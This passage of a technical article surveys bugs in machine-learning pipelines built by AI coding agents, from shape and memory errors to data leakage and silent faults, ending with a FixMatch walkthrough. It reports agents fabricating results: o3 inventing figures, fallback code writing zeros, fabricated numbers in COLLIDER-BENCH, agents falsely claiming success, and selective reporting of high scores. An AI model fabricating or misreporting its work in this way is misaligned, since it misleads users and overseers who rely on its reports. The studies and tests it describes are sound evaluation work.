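images = images + shift
```

The code is supposed to add one number to each colour channel of each of eight images. PyTorch lines up the two shapes from the right, so it compares the image width of 64 with the 3 channels and raises `RuntimeError: The size of tensor a (64) must match the size of tensor b (3)`. Writing `shift[:, :, None, None]` reshapes `shift` to (8, 3, 1, 1), so PyTorch repeats each value across the whole channel.

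The data and the model must also use the same number type. Tables loaded with pandas usually hold 64-bit floating-point numbers, while a PyTorch model's weights are 32-bit by default. Passing such a table into the model without converting it raises `mat1 and mat2 must have the same dtype, but got Double and Float`. Converting the input with `.float()` fixes this.

A third requirement is that the data and the model sit in the same memory, either the computer's or the GPU's:

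```python
model = model.to("cuda")
for images, labels in loader:
    loss = loss_fn(model(images), labels)
```

A run crashes if the model is on the GPU, which PyTorch calls `cuda`, but the input images are still on the CPU. The error reads `Input type (torch.FloatTensor) and weight type (torch.cuda.FloatTensor) should be the same`. Because the message refers to types, an agent may try to change the images' data type instead of moving them to the GPU. If it then moves the images but not the labels, the loss function raises a second device error.

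Shape problems account for 91 of the 421 faults in GPT-4o's functions, summed across four fault categories. Some occurred in edge cases, such as an empty batch, and in others the function returned an array of the wrong shape. The hardcoded shapes in DiscoBench cause a related problem, but only when the data changes.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues based their categories on a 2024 taxonomy of bugs in general-purpose generated code by Tambon and colleagues, who studied an older family of models, CodeGen. Syntax errors, careless mistakes and unfinished code were far more common in that earlier study, and GPT-4o made no syntax errors in the functions that failed. Misreading the request was common in both general-purpose and deep-learning code, but more so in deep learning, where it was the largest category, with 120 faults. The researchers had to add a category for errors in arithmetic and logic,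 which accounted for 72 faults.

This comparison changes the model as well as the type of code, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from deep learning. The drop in syntax errors is probably due to a better model. The shape errors are easier to attribute to deep learning, since general-purpose code rarely handles four-dimensional arrays. GPT-4o's code also had more shape problems than the human-written deep-learning code in a 2019 study of bugs, while misused library functions were common in both.

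GPT-4o passed all the tests for only 33% of the functions that prepare data or process outputs, 31% of those for training and 26% of those that build the model. Not all of its failures were fatal bugs, because a function can run without an error and still return the wrong numbers.

### Exhausted memory

```python
model.eval()
outputs = []
for images in test_loader:
    outputs.append(model(images.to("cuda")))
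```

This program has finished training and only has to make predictions. But PyTorch keeps each batch's intermediate results in case the program later needs them to adjust the weights, and `model.eval()` doesn't turn that off. The GPU's memory fills up batch by batch until PyTorch raises `OutOfMemoryError: CUDA out of memory`. Putting the loop inside `with torch.no_grad():` and moving each output to the computer's main memory fixes the bug.

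Making the batches smaller, the most common repair for this error, doesn't work here because the stored results for all the pictures take up the same total memory at any batch size. It works when a single batch is too large for the GPU. An agent that reads only the error message could keep halving the batch size and crash every time.

Main memory can run out too. The 100,000 training pictures in TinyImageNet take up about 1.2 GB when stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing the whole array by 255 in NumPy, the Python array library, creates a second array of 64-bit decimals that needs another 9.8 GB. If the machine can't hold both, the operating system may end the process with only the word "Killed" and no Python error, so the agent has no line number to start debugging from. Loading and rescaling the pictures one batch at a time avoids the problem.

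### Training that outlasts the budget

```python
for epoch in range(200):
    train_one_pass(model)
torch.save(model.state_dict(), "model.pt")
```

A program can contain no error that Python could report and still leave no result because it runs past the scaffold's time limit. If each training step takes a quarter of a second, one pass over the TinyImageNet training set (352 steps) takes 88 seconds, and 200 passes take 4.9 hours. A scaffold with a four-hour limit would stop this program after about 160 passes, with nothing saved. Agents in MLE-bench rarely mentioned how long their code would take. To avoid this failure, an agent should time a few steps before choosing the number of passes, save the model after each pass, and leave the loop early enough to make predictions.

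A method that is fast on a sample can also be far too slow on the full data. One task that Ovcharenko and colleagues used, from a database competition, involves finding records that describe the same thing. mini-SWE-agent wrote a program that compares every record with every other. The training sample has 2,006 rows, or about two million pairs, which would take two seconds at a million comparisons per second. The test data has 1.2 million rows and up to 740 billion pairs, which would take more than eight days at the same speed. The usual fix is to compare only records that share some feature, such as a brand name, and designing such a filter was the competition task.

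Limits on single commands also cause trouble. Li and colleagues stop any piece of code after 200 seconds and allow 30 exchanges between the agent and the simulated analyst. Gemini 2.5 Pro's frequent requests for confirmation sometimes used up all 30 exchanges before it finished.

In the installation tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex set its own waiting time for every shell command, while Gemini 3.1 Pro set one for only 2% of its commands. Gemini's scaffold therefore often stopped waiting before a command had finished, and the agent spent extra steps checking what had happened. The researchers do not claim that setting waiting times would have raised Gemini's success rate.

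### Output files that the grader rejects

Suppose a task requires columns named "ID" and "Sold", a yes or no in the second column, and one row for every test example. This code breaks all of these rules:

```python
out = pd.DataFrame({"id": test_ids[:20], "Sold": probabilities[:20]})
out.to_csv("submission.csv")
```

The name "id" has the wrong capitalisation, the answers are probabilities, and the file contains only the first 20 rows. The last line also adds an unnamed column of row numbers, which pandas writes unless the code includes `index=False`. Li and colleagues observed all four kinds of mistake. DeepSeek-R1, for example, submitted only the first 20 predictions.

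The agent's program finishes normally. The error, such as `KeyError: 'ID'`, appears in the grader's program, often after the run has ended. A short check inside the pipeline can bring the error forward to a point where the agent can still fix it:

```python
sample = pd.read_csv("sample_submission.csv")
assert list(out.columns) == list(sample.columns)
assert len(out) == len(test_ids)
```

This check would catch the wrong column name and the missing rows, but not the probabilities. It also has to read the saved file back to catch the extra column, because pandas adds that column only when writing the file.

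Other invalid submissions in IDA-Bench came from agents that created no file, ran out of time or ignored an error message. The table shows how often each model delivered a valid file and how often its result matched or beat the original human notebook.

| Model | Valid file | Reached the human result, all runs | Reached the human result, valid files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 40% | 40% |
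| o4-mini | 96% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 24% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 40% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 12% | 18% |
| o3 | 12% | 4% | 33% |

A valid file was poor evidence of good predictions. DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini delivered valid files equally often, but o4-mini's files reached the human result far more often. The 33% for o3 is based on only three valid files, one of which reached the human result. The comparison also partly measures how closely a model follows suggestions, because the simulated analyst passes on the human author's ideas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes finished its analysis before the simulated analyst had made a useful suggestion.

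### Stopping before the work is done

o3 did so badly in IDA-Bench mainly because it hardly wrote any code, averaging 1.08 pieces per run. In some runs it described results that it had never computed, including invented figures. A scaffold can catch this failure easily by refusing to end the run until a file exists.

Failures are harder to catch when an agent has done real work and ends the run as if the task were complete. Wang and colleagues found that agents ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves, instead of reaching a time or step limit. GPT-5.4-Mini ended 42 of its 47 failed runs this way, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended only 5 of its 27. In their written reports, the agents claimed success in 60 of the 102 runs and partial success in another 32.

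In 86 of these 102 runs, the agent ran a meaningful check on the real code, but the check covered the wrong thing or too little of the code. The other 16 relied entirely on superficial checks, such as importing a library. Telling agents to test their work before they finish would therefore not be enough, because the check also has to resemble the final job.

One case involved AdaLoRA, a method for adapting large language models to new tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own library and ran a small test, roughly like this:

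```python
from loralib import SVDLinear
layer = SVDLinear(16, 16, r=4)
print(layer(torch.randn(2, 16)).shape)
```

The test passed, and the agent reported success. The hidden check then ran the paper's training script with 64 examples and three training steps, but the script stopped with `ModuleNotFoundError` because the `huggingface_hub` package was missing. The agent could have found the problem within minutes by running the same script on a few examples. Similarly, an agent building a pipeline can run every stage on a small sample, from loading the data to writing the file.

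Agents can also lose patience with long jobs. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets 20 research tasks on language models in which the agent starts with working code and tries to improve it. Agents took more than 11 hours to reach their best results, and the researchers list impatience and poor management of computing resources among the agents' main weaknesses. Agents showed these weaknesses even though the software let them start training in the background, collect the output later, and use a sleep command to wait without issuing pointless commands.

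Wu and colleagues allow up to four submissions, so an agent that gives up early out of impatience may already have a valid result, though a worse one than it could have achieved. If a pipeline writes its output only at the very end, giving up early would leave nothing to grade.

### The first cause and the last error

The error that ends a run is often a consequence of an earlier one. Suppose an agent works in a notebook, where code runs in blocks and variables carry over from one block to the next:

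```python
train = pd.read_csv("train.csv")
train["day"] = pd.to_datetime(train["date"]).dt.day
features = train.drop(columns="target")
```

If one date in the file is malformed, the second line fails and the third never runs. If the agent overlooks this and uses `features` in the next block, it gets `NameError: name 'features' is not defined`. A count based on the last error would record an undefined variable, although the cause was a bad date. Li and colleagues observed DeepSeek-V3 carrying on in this way, as if a half-finished block had run completely.

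The first cause is the earliest fault that must be fixed for the run to succeed. A run may have several such faults, and the last error reveals only one of them. In a 2014 image-generation task, Wang and colleagues found the wrong version of one library, an outdated copy of another and no software for using the GPU. Fixing any one of these would only have exposed the next.

The data on failures come from the errors in the logs and from a separate AI agent that inspected each failed machine and diagnosed the problem. The two sources differ greatly. In the logs, 32 of the 181 failed runs had a dependency error and 5 had a compilation error. The diagnoses list package or version problems in 41 of the 50 tasks that at least one agent failed, and problems building software also in 41.

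Part of this gap comes from the counting method. A task counts towards a category if even one failed run had the problem, including as a secondary issue, and the researchers sorted the AI diagnoses by keyword. The diagnoses could also be wrong. But the gap is so large that someone reading only the logs would underestimate how often packages and build tools contribute to a failure. The 19 tasks that every agent failed averaged 3.5 types of problem, compared with 2.6 for tasks with mixed results.

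After a failed command, agents in successful runs read logs or changed the command 53% of the time, compared with 36% in failed runs, where agents more often waited or repeated the same action. This doesn't prove that reading logs leads to success, because easier faults may also have clearer logs.

### Why the shares can't be pooled

A ranking of the most common bugs averaged across the five studies would depend mostly on which studies were included. Deep-Bench supplies an environment with all the required packages, so a missing package should almost never cause a failure there, while in DeployBench the agent's task is to install the packages. Adding more runs from either one would change where missing packages rank, even if agents built pipelines the same way as before.

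The studies also count different things. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues count faults, and their 421 labels cover about 359 failed functions, so some functions probably have more than one. Tran and colleagues count failed tasks, but the shares for one of their simpler agents add up to 110%. Li and colleagues sort invalid files from six models by reason. With one run per task, the valid rates imply 35 invalid files, 22 of them from o3, so the breakdown mostly describes o3.

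Shares of failures can hide differences in how often agents fail. Imports and dependencies caused 34% of failures for both Codex and Claude Code with Opus, but Codex failed less often, so these bugs affected 23% of its tasks and 27% of Claude Code's. If an agent fixed all of its import problems, every other bug would make up a larger share of its failures, even if none became more frequent.

Most of the categories also include both fatal and silent bugs. Ovcharenko and colleagues give six examples of pipelines their agents could not build correctly, and only three involve a crash or a program too slow for the full data.

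| Agent | Task | What went wrong | Type of bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Rate empathy in online conversations | Crashed on a JSON file | Fatal |
| AIDE | Label photographs | Used a non-existent library | Fatal |
| AIDE | Improve predictions for a minority group | Let information leak from the test data | Silent |
| mini-SWE-agent | Predict film revenue | Let information leak from the test data | Silent |
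| mini-SWE-agent | Find matching records | Compared every pair | Fatal if time runs out |
| mini-SWE-agent | Label photographs | Returned random labels | Silent |

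## Bugs that let a run finish with a wrong result

Python raises an error when it can't carry out an instruction, but it can't check whether the instruction makes sense for the data. Such mistakes are hard to notice in machine-learning code because training adapts to them. If a program attaches 30% of the labels to the wrong pictures, training still adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so the printed loss still falls. The run might end with an accuracy of 61%, and a programmer couldn't tell from that number that correct code would have reached 70%. A programmer can test a sorting function on a list with a known correct order, but nobody knows in advance how accurate a new model should be.

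Even expert programmers miss these bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the silent bugs in libraries such as PyTorch into nine types, only one of which has a fully general check. The paper's testing tool found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, about three-quarters of them more than three years old.

### Data leakage

Leakage occurs when a model learns from information that it won't have when it makes real predictions. AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector*, give the usual rule for avoiding it: fit the model on the training data, check it as often as necessary on the validation data, and use the test data only once. This code breaks the rule:

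```python
scaler = StandardScaler().fit(all_rows)
train, valid = split(scaler.transform(all_rows))
```

Validation data leaks into training when a scaler calculates its averages from the validation rows as well as the training rows. This usually distorts the validation score very little, but the distortion can be very large when the leaked data includes the labels.

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 yes-or-no measurements for each of 50 patients, and every measurement and label is a coin flip. No model can be more than 50% accurate on new patients. An agent keeps the 21 measurements that agree with the labels most often and builds a model that predicts each label by a majority vote of those measurements. It then runs five-fold cross-validation, which trains on 40 patients and tests on the other ten, five times, so that each patient is tested once.

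```python
agree = (X == y[:, None]).mean(axis=0)
best = agree.argsort()[-21:]
score = cross_val_score(MajorityVote(), X[:, best], y, cv=5).mean()
```

A random measurement agrees with 25 of the 50 labels on average. The chance that it agrees with 35 or more is only 0.33%, but among 5,000 measurements about 16 will do so by luck. The best 21 agree with the labels for about 70.5% of patients. Since their errors are independent, the chance that at least 11 of the 21 votes are right for a given patient is

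Σ C(21, k) · 0.705^k · 0.295^(21−k), summed from k = 11 to 21, ≈ 0.98

| Where the agent selects measurements | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| On all 50 patients, before cross-validation | 98% | 50% |
| On the 40 training patients in each round | About 50% | 50% |

Cross-validation can't expose the mistake because the measurements were chosen using data from all the patients, including the ten tested in each round. Choosing the measurements again in each round, using only the training patients, fixes it.

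### How often agents' models leak

*MLE-STAR* (2025), an agent for building pipelines, includes a separate leakage checker because its developers saw generated scripts use test data while preparing the training set. The checker extracts the preprocessing code and rewrites it if it finds a leak.

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted leaks in a more controlled setting. Agents chose the inputs for a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. The records included length of stay, procedures and later complications, none of which a hospital knows at admission. The agents' goal was to maximise AUROC, the chance that a patient who died gets a higher risk score than one who survived.

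| Language model | Runs with a leak, no prediction time given | Runs with a leak, told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The leaks in the first column are partly due to the prompt, which didn't tell agents when the prediction had to be made, so they broke no instruction. The newer models obeyed the rule once they were given it, but ten runs without a leak are still compatible with a leak rate of up to 31%. A simple selection program with no language model also chose every leaking input in all ten of its runs, so any agent that only tries to raise the score is likely to find these leaks.

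The size of the error depends on the metric. On real records of about 431,000 admissions, the leaks raised AUROC by only 0.07 but raised AUPRC, which measures how well a model picks out the rare deaths, by 0.38. Someone who looked only at AUROC could easily mistake the leak for a modest improvement.

Agents that could use test data during training don't always do so. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two systems that automate whole research projects. It flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limited a model trained without the test data to about 80% or 70% accuracy, and found no sign that either system had looked at the test data during training. However, both systems favoured experiments with high test scores when choosing what to report. This also makes the results look better than they are, because the best of many noisy scores is partly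 luck.

### Differences between training and prediction

A model can learn correctly and then receive the wrong inputs:

```python
train_x = (train_x / 255 - mean) / std
valid_x = (valid_x / 255 - mean) / std
preds = model(test_x / 255)
```

The last line leaves out part of the rescaling, so the test pictures look unlike anything in the training set. The validation score is normal because the program prepared the validation pictures correctly.

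Wrong row order has the same effect, and it doesn't take a deliberate shuffle:

```python
files = sorted(os.listdir("test"))
out = pd.DataFrame({"id": range(1, len(files) + 1), "label": preds})
```

Python sorts file names as text, so `10.jpg` comes before `2.jpg`. The predictions follow that order, but the identifiers are in numerical order, so nearly every prediction is matched to the wrong image.

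In an example from *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a label index that was off by one left the validation score at 0.953 but reduced the test score to 0.017. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (Morabito and Wu, 2025) reports that standard validation often missed faults in pipelines that language models had written for small devices. These faults included code that compiled but broke a later stage.

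Some parts of a neural network are also meant to behave differently in training and prediction:

```python
model = build_model()
model.load_state_dict(torch.load("model.pt"))
preds = model(test_x)
```

A new PyTorch model starts in training mode, and this code never calls `model.eval()` to switch it off. Dropout therefore keeps setting a random share of the network's internal values to zero, and batch normalisation rescales each picture using the average of its current batch instead of the average from training. Each prediction then depends partly on chance and on which other pictures are in the batch. Accuracy may drop by only a few points if the batches are large and mixed. Predicting the same pictures twice, in different batches, will usually expose the bug.

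### The wrong loss or metric

```python
probs = torch.softmax(model(images), dim=1)
loss = F.cross_entropy(probs, labels)
```

PyTorch's `cross_entropy` expects raw scores and applies softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, by itself. Here the program applies it twice. The values that reach the loss function all lie between 0 and 1, so with 200 classes even a perfect prediction has a loss of

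log(1 + 199/e) ≈ 4.3

An untrained network's loss still starts near the expected 5.3, so the first printout looks normal. The loss then falls slowly towards 4.3, which looks like the result of a hard task or a weak model.

A miscalculated metric can spoil a whole series of experiments. *AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents train small language models and measure the error in bits per byte of text. GPT-5.1-mini got the conversion to bits per byte wrong in all 33 of its experiments, and its results ranged from zero to infinity. It identified the problem in its notes only after it had used up its budget.

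Those values were obviously wrong, but other errors were harder to see. In a traffic forecasting project, the leaderboard mixed scores from quick trials on 10 examples with scores from the full 6,034, so a program could rank highly after almost no testing.

Training can also skip work without raising an error. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes repair tasks built around such bugs. In one, a pass through the training data finishes without processing any batches. In another, the reported loss leaves out one of its terms.

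### Fallbacks and fabricated results

An agent can turn a fatal bug into a silent one with a few lines of code:

```python
try:
    preds = model.predict(test_x)
except Exception:
    preds = np.zeros(len(test_x))
```

If prediction fails for any reason, the program writes a file of zeros and exits normally. The score may still look good. For example, if 2% of patients die and zero means survival, the file is 98% accurate.

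*COLLIDER-BENCH* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) audits agents' work for this kind of substitution. In its particle-physics tasks, an agent reads a published paper on a search for new particles, simulates the collisions, applies the paper's selection rules and submits the number of events it expects in each energy range. The published numbers are easy to find, both in papers and online, so a plausible answer doesn't prove that the agent ran the simulation.

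The audit uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, as a judge. It receives the submitted numbers, the agent's scripts and report, a long extract from the session log, and the hidden reference values, which it uses only to detect copying. It then gives one of three verdicts:

- *passed* if the numbers come from a real simulation and analysis, however inaccurate;
- *failed* if the agent submitted nothing that can be scored;
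- *fabricated* if the agent submitted numbers that don't trace back to a complete pipeline.

Of 364 runs, 87% passed, 6% failed and 6% produced fabricated results. A format check alone would have accepted the fabricated results, so it would have caught only about half of the runs without a genuine result. The fabrications included hard-coded fallback arrays, invented efficiencies, and published values used after a simulation had selected no events. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced most of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed almost every time.

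A pass shows only that the numbers have a genuine source. In one run that passed, Opus 4.7 found that its simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible and fixed the code. The corrected simulation didn't finish in time, so the submitted numbers came from the faulty version.

Language models are better at finding flawed methods in automated research when they have the logs and code as well as the finished paper. In a test by Luo and colleagues, a model was right 74% of the time with all three, but only 51% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as guessing. Auditors with access to records of the work can still miss omissions. In one case in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), all three AI auditors failed to notice that a report had dropped a warning about using the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it.

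### Confident patches that don't work

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured the gap between finishing a task and getting it right, but for bug fixing in general software, not pipeline building. Four models each attempted 50 tasks from five Python projects, with five runs per task. The submit rate is the share of runs that delivered a patch (a set of code changes), and the resolve rate is the share of runs whose patch passed the project's tests.

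| Language model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Submitted patches that worked | Tasks with five patches, none working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 had the highest submit rate and Gemini the lowest, although Gemini fixed more bugs and its patches were the most likely to work. Mehta calls Gemini's unfinished runs honest failures. That is generous, since in at least one task Gemini repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit, but a user can at least see that such a run has failed.

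Repeating a run often produced the same mistake. One task required the agent to remove an unwanted data conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it, and no patch passed. For most tasks, a model's runs either all succeeded or all failed, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Mehta tried two instructions, which he calls guards, to make agents think before editing. One told the agent to explain the bug and its planned fix first. This changed Claude's resolve rate from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. The other told GPT-5 to write and run a small failing test first, which left its resolve rate at 44.0%. It reduced the number of tasks with five useless patches from 19 to 16, but runs took about 60% more steps. An agent that misunderstands a bug may well write a test based on the same misunderstanding.

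These results agree with the small effect of prompted checking that Wiedmann and colleagues found. Forcing an agent to take a measurement may work better. In *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues and Rodrigues, 2026), agents wrote code for mechanical parts. Agents that worked in a single step were silently wrong in 14.1% of attempts, compared with 3.2% for agents that had to measure the part before claiming success. Unlike a part with specified dimensions, however, a new model has no specified accuracy to check against.

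### Tests that reveal silent bugs

One quick test that machine-learning engineers use to find silent bugs is to compare a model's validation score with that of a trivial predictor, such as one that always picks the most common class. A model that can't beat the trivial predictor has probably learned nothing, perhaps because the labels don't match the inputs. In one run by Wu and colleagues, an agent found a bug because the validation score was no better than chance. The test misses any bug that leaves the score above the trivial level, and leakage makes the test easier to pass by inflating the score.

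Another test is whether the model can memorise a single batch of perhaps 32 examples, with dropout and random data augmentation turned off. The loss should come close to zero. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the model, the loss function or the weight updates. A model that applies softmax twice clearly fails because its loss gets stuck at 4.3. But a large network can memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones, so passing doesn't show that the data is correct.

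The shuffled-label test randomly reassigns the labels and reruns the pipeline, which should then do no better than chance on the validation data. In the coin-flip example, the pipeline would still report 98% accuracy, exposing the leak. The agent has to shuffle the labels before using them to select the measurements. If it shuffles afterwards, accuracy falls to about 50% and the pipeline looks sound. The test also misses the leaks in LeakBench, because shuffling breaks the link between a patient's death and the length of stay.

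All three tests can miss bugs in the final prediction code. To find them, an agent can run some labelled validation examples through the code that writes the submission, as if they were test data, and score the resulting file.

| Bug | Trivial predictor | One batch | Shuffled labels | Scoring a practice file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels attached to the wrong inputs | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Softmax applied twice | Rarely | Yes | No | Rarely |
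| Features selected on all the data | No | No | Yes | No |
| Test inputs rescaled differently | No | No | No | Yes |
| Predictions in the wrong order | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fallback to constant predictions | No | No | No | If the same error occurs |
| Input unknown at prediction time | No | No | No | No |

No score calculated from the same records can reveal the last bug in the table. Someone has to check when each input becomes available.

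Wu and colleagues had one agent insert bugs into working pipelines for the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite, then tested how well other agents found them. In the versions with one, five or ten bugs, nearly all the bugs lowered the score without causing a crash. Every model they examined in detail fixed fewer of the bugs that left the validation score unchanged than of those that lowered it.

A restored score was also poor evidence that every bug had been fixed. With ten bugs per pipeline, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 92.2% of the original performance on average but fixed every bug in 13.6% of the pipelines. With one bug per pipeline, it fully repaired 95.5% of them. The bugs were inserted for the test, and agents may make different mistakes in their own code, although a domain expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible in real projects.

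### Whether fewer crashes mean more silent bugs

An agent rewarded for any valid file gets the same reward for hiding an error as for fixing it, and hiding it is often easier. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 are correct, 10 have a silent bug and 30 crash. Under pressure to deliver a file, the agent repairs 20 of the crashing programs and adds a fallback that hides the error in the other 10. The failure rate drops from 30% to zero and the number of correct results rises to 80. But the number of silent bugs doubles, and the share of delivered files that contain one rises from 14% to 20%.

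A direct test would compare the same agent with and without such a reward and inspect the code for silent bugs. The existing evidence is indirect. The fallback arrays in Collider-Bench show that agents sometimes replace a failed calculation with made-up numbers. GPT-5 and Llama 4, which nearly always submitted a patch, had the most tasks with five useless patches.

Other results are evidence against a general trade-off. Claude 4.5 Sonnet submitted almost as often as Llama 4 but had far fewer such tasks, and the strongest models in Collider-Bench rarely failed or fabricated anything. In an electricity forecasting project by Hogan and colleagues, 55% of GPT-5.2's experiments failed, and some of the others had suspiciously low errors, probably because of leakage. So crashes and silent bugs can both be common in the same project.

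The AIRS-Bench results also suggest that most rescued runs are genuine. With gpt-oss-120b, tree search more than doubled the share of valid results, but the average score of valid results barely changed. It should have fallen sharply if most of the additional results had been constant predictions. The trade-off is probably most serious when an agent can't fix an error but still has to deliver something.

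Developers can reduce the incentive by rewarding more than a valid file. Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, partly with a reward based on the recovered score and the number of inserted bugs the model fixed. They also checked that the program still ran the repaired modules, so the model couldn't earn the reward by bypassing them. After training, the model fully repaired 72.7% of pipelines with one bug, up from 13.6%. When it wrote pipelines from scratch, however, its scores improved in some settings and fell in others.

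## Semi-supervised learning worked through stage by stage

Semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, is especially prone to silent bugs. If the code for the unlabelled examples does nothing or is slightly wrong, training on the labelled examples still lowers the loss, and the run ends with a plausible score.

### When unlabelled data helps

A model can learn from unlabelled photos which ones look alike. If similar photos usually belong to the same class, a few labels can be enough to classify large groups of them. A model trained on only ten labelled photos of cats and dogs might draw the boundary between the two classes through the middle of a group of similar cats. With another 990 unlabelled photos, it can move the boundary into the gap between groups of similar photos.

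The gains can be very large. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simple semi-supervised method and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of a model trained only on the labelled images, with the same random distortions.

| Dataset | Labels | Labelled images only | FixMatch |
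|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 36.0% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 60.9% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 87.3% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 20.5% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 67.5% | 77.4% |

The benefit shrinks as the number of labels grows. With very few labels, it also depends on which images are labelled. With one randomly chosen labelled image per class on CIFAR-10, FixMatch's accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. When the ten labelled images were all unusual examples of their classes, accuracy was 10%, the same as random guessing.

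Unlabelled data can also make a model worse. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) trained models to recognise six kinds of animal and varied how many of the unlabelled images came from other classes, such as vehicles. With enough of these images, the models did worse than one trained only on the labelled data. The survey *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (2022) describes the same problem across typical methods, which often assume that the labelled and unlabelled data come from similar sources.

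Unlabelled data adds less when training starts from a pretrained model. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting a small part of a large image model on the labelled images alone often matched semi-supervised methods. With the model DINOv2 and an adjustment method called LoRA, labelled-only training averaged 56.0% accuracy over 12 settings, while the semi-supervised method FixMatch averaged 47.6%. On KITTI, a task of judging distances in driving photos, FixMatch scored 14.8% with five labels per class, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four classes.

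FixMatch can therefore do worse than ordinary training even when the code is correct. This makes bugs harder to detect, because an agent that sees a disappointing score can't tell whether it made a mistake or the method doesn't suit the data.

### The FixMatch algorithm

FixMatch trains the model on its own confident predictions. It makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image. The weak copy is flipped or shifted a little, while the strong copy is heavily distorted, for example with altered colours and a blanked-out square. The model predicts the class of the weak copy, and if it is confident enough, that prediction becomes a pseudo-label, which the program treats as the true label. The model is then trained to predict the same class from the strong copy, which is harder.

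Each training step uses B labelled images and μB unlabelled ones. For an unlabelled image u, let q be the list of class probabilities that the model gives its weak copy, and q̂ the most probable class. H is the cross-entropy loss, and τ is the confidence threshold. The two parts of the loss are

loss_s = (1/B) · Σ H(true label, prediction for weak copy of x)

loss_u = (1/μB) · Σ 1[max(q) ≥ τ] · H(q̂, prediction for strong copy of u)

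where the first sum runs over the labelled images x and the second over the unlabelled images u. The bracket equals 1 if the model is confident enough and 0 if it isn't. The program minimises loss_s + λ·loss_u, where λ sets the weight of the unlabelled images. For CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues used B = 64, μ = 7, τ = 0.95 and λ = 1, and trained for about a million steps.

In PyTorch, one step looks like this:

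```python
x, y = next(labelled)                # 64 images and labels
u_weak, u_strong = next(unlabelled)  # two copies of 448 images
with torch.no_grad():
    q = torch.softmax(model(u_weak), dim=1)
    conf, pseudo = q.max(dim=1)
mask = (conf >= 0.95).float()
loss_s = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y)
each = F.cross_entropy(model(u_strong), pseudo, reduction="none")
loss_u = (each * mask).mean()
loss = loss_s + loss_u
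```

### One step in numbers

Suppose the model gives one image's weak copy a 97% chance of being a cat. That exceeds the 95% threshold, so "cat" becomes the pseudo-label. If the model gives the strong copy only a 60% chance of being a cat, the image's loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. Another image's weak copy gets an 80% chance of being a dog. That is below the threshold, so this image adds nothing to the loss.

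If 30% of the 448 unlabelled images pass the threshold, about 134 contribute to the loss. If their average loss is 0.60, their losses add up to about 80. The program divides this sum by all 448 images, including those that failed the threshold, so loss_u is 0.18. If loss_s is 0.30, the total loss is 0.48.

A programmer could easily divide by 134 instead, since an average over the images that count seems natural. Then loss_u is 0.60, about 3.3 times larger, and the unlabelled images supply two-thirds of the total loss instead of just over a third. This mistake can come from code that looks tidier than the original:

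```python
pseudo[conf < 0.95] = -100
loss_u = F.cross_entropy(model(u_strong), pseudo)
```

PyTorch ignores any label of −100 by default, so this correctly skips the uncertain images. But it also leaves them out of the average.

The error shrinks during training as more images pass the threshold. Early on, when perhaps 2% pass, the unlabelled term is 50 times too heavy. By the end of one of Sohn and colleagues' runs, 98% passed, so the two versions of the formula would give almost the same result. The bug adds the most weight to pseudo-labels when the model is least accurate. Sohn and colleagues suggest that the correct formula doesn't need a gradually rising λ because few images pass at first, so the weight of the unlabelled data rises on its own as more pass.

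### What breaks at each stage

FixMatch adds a second data loader, two kinds of distortion, a pseudo-labelling step and a second loss to an ordinary pipeline, and each of these can fail. The examples below assume CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, 250 of them labelled.

#### Choosing the images

```python
labelled = train_files[:250]
pool = glob("data/**/*.png", recursive=True)
```

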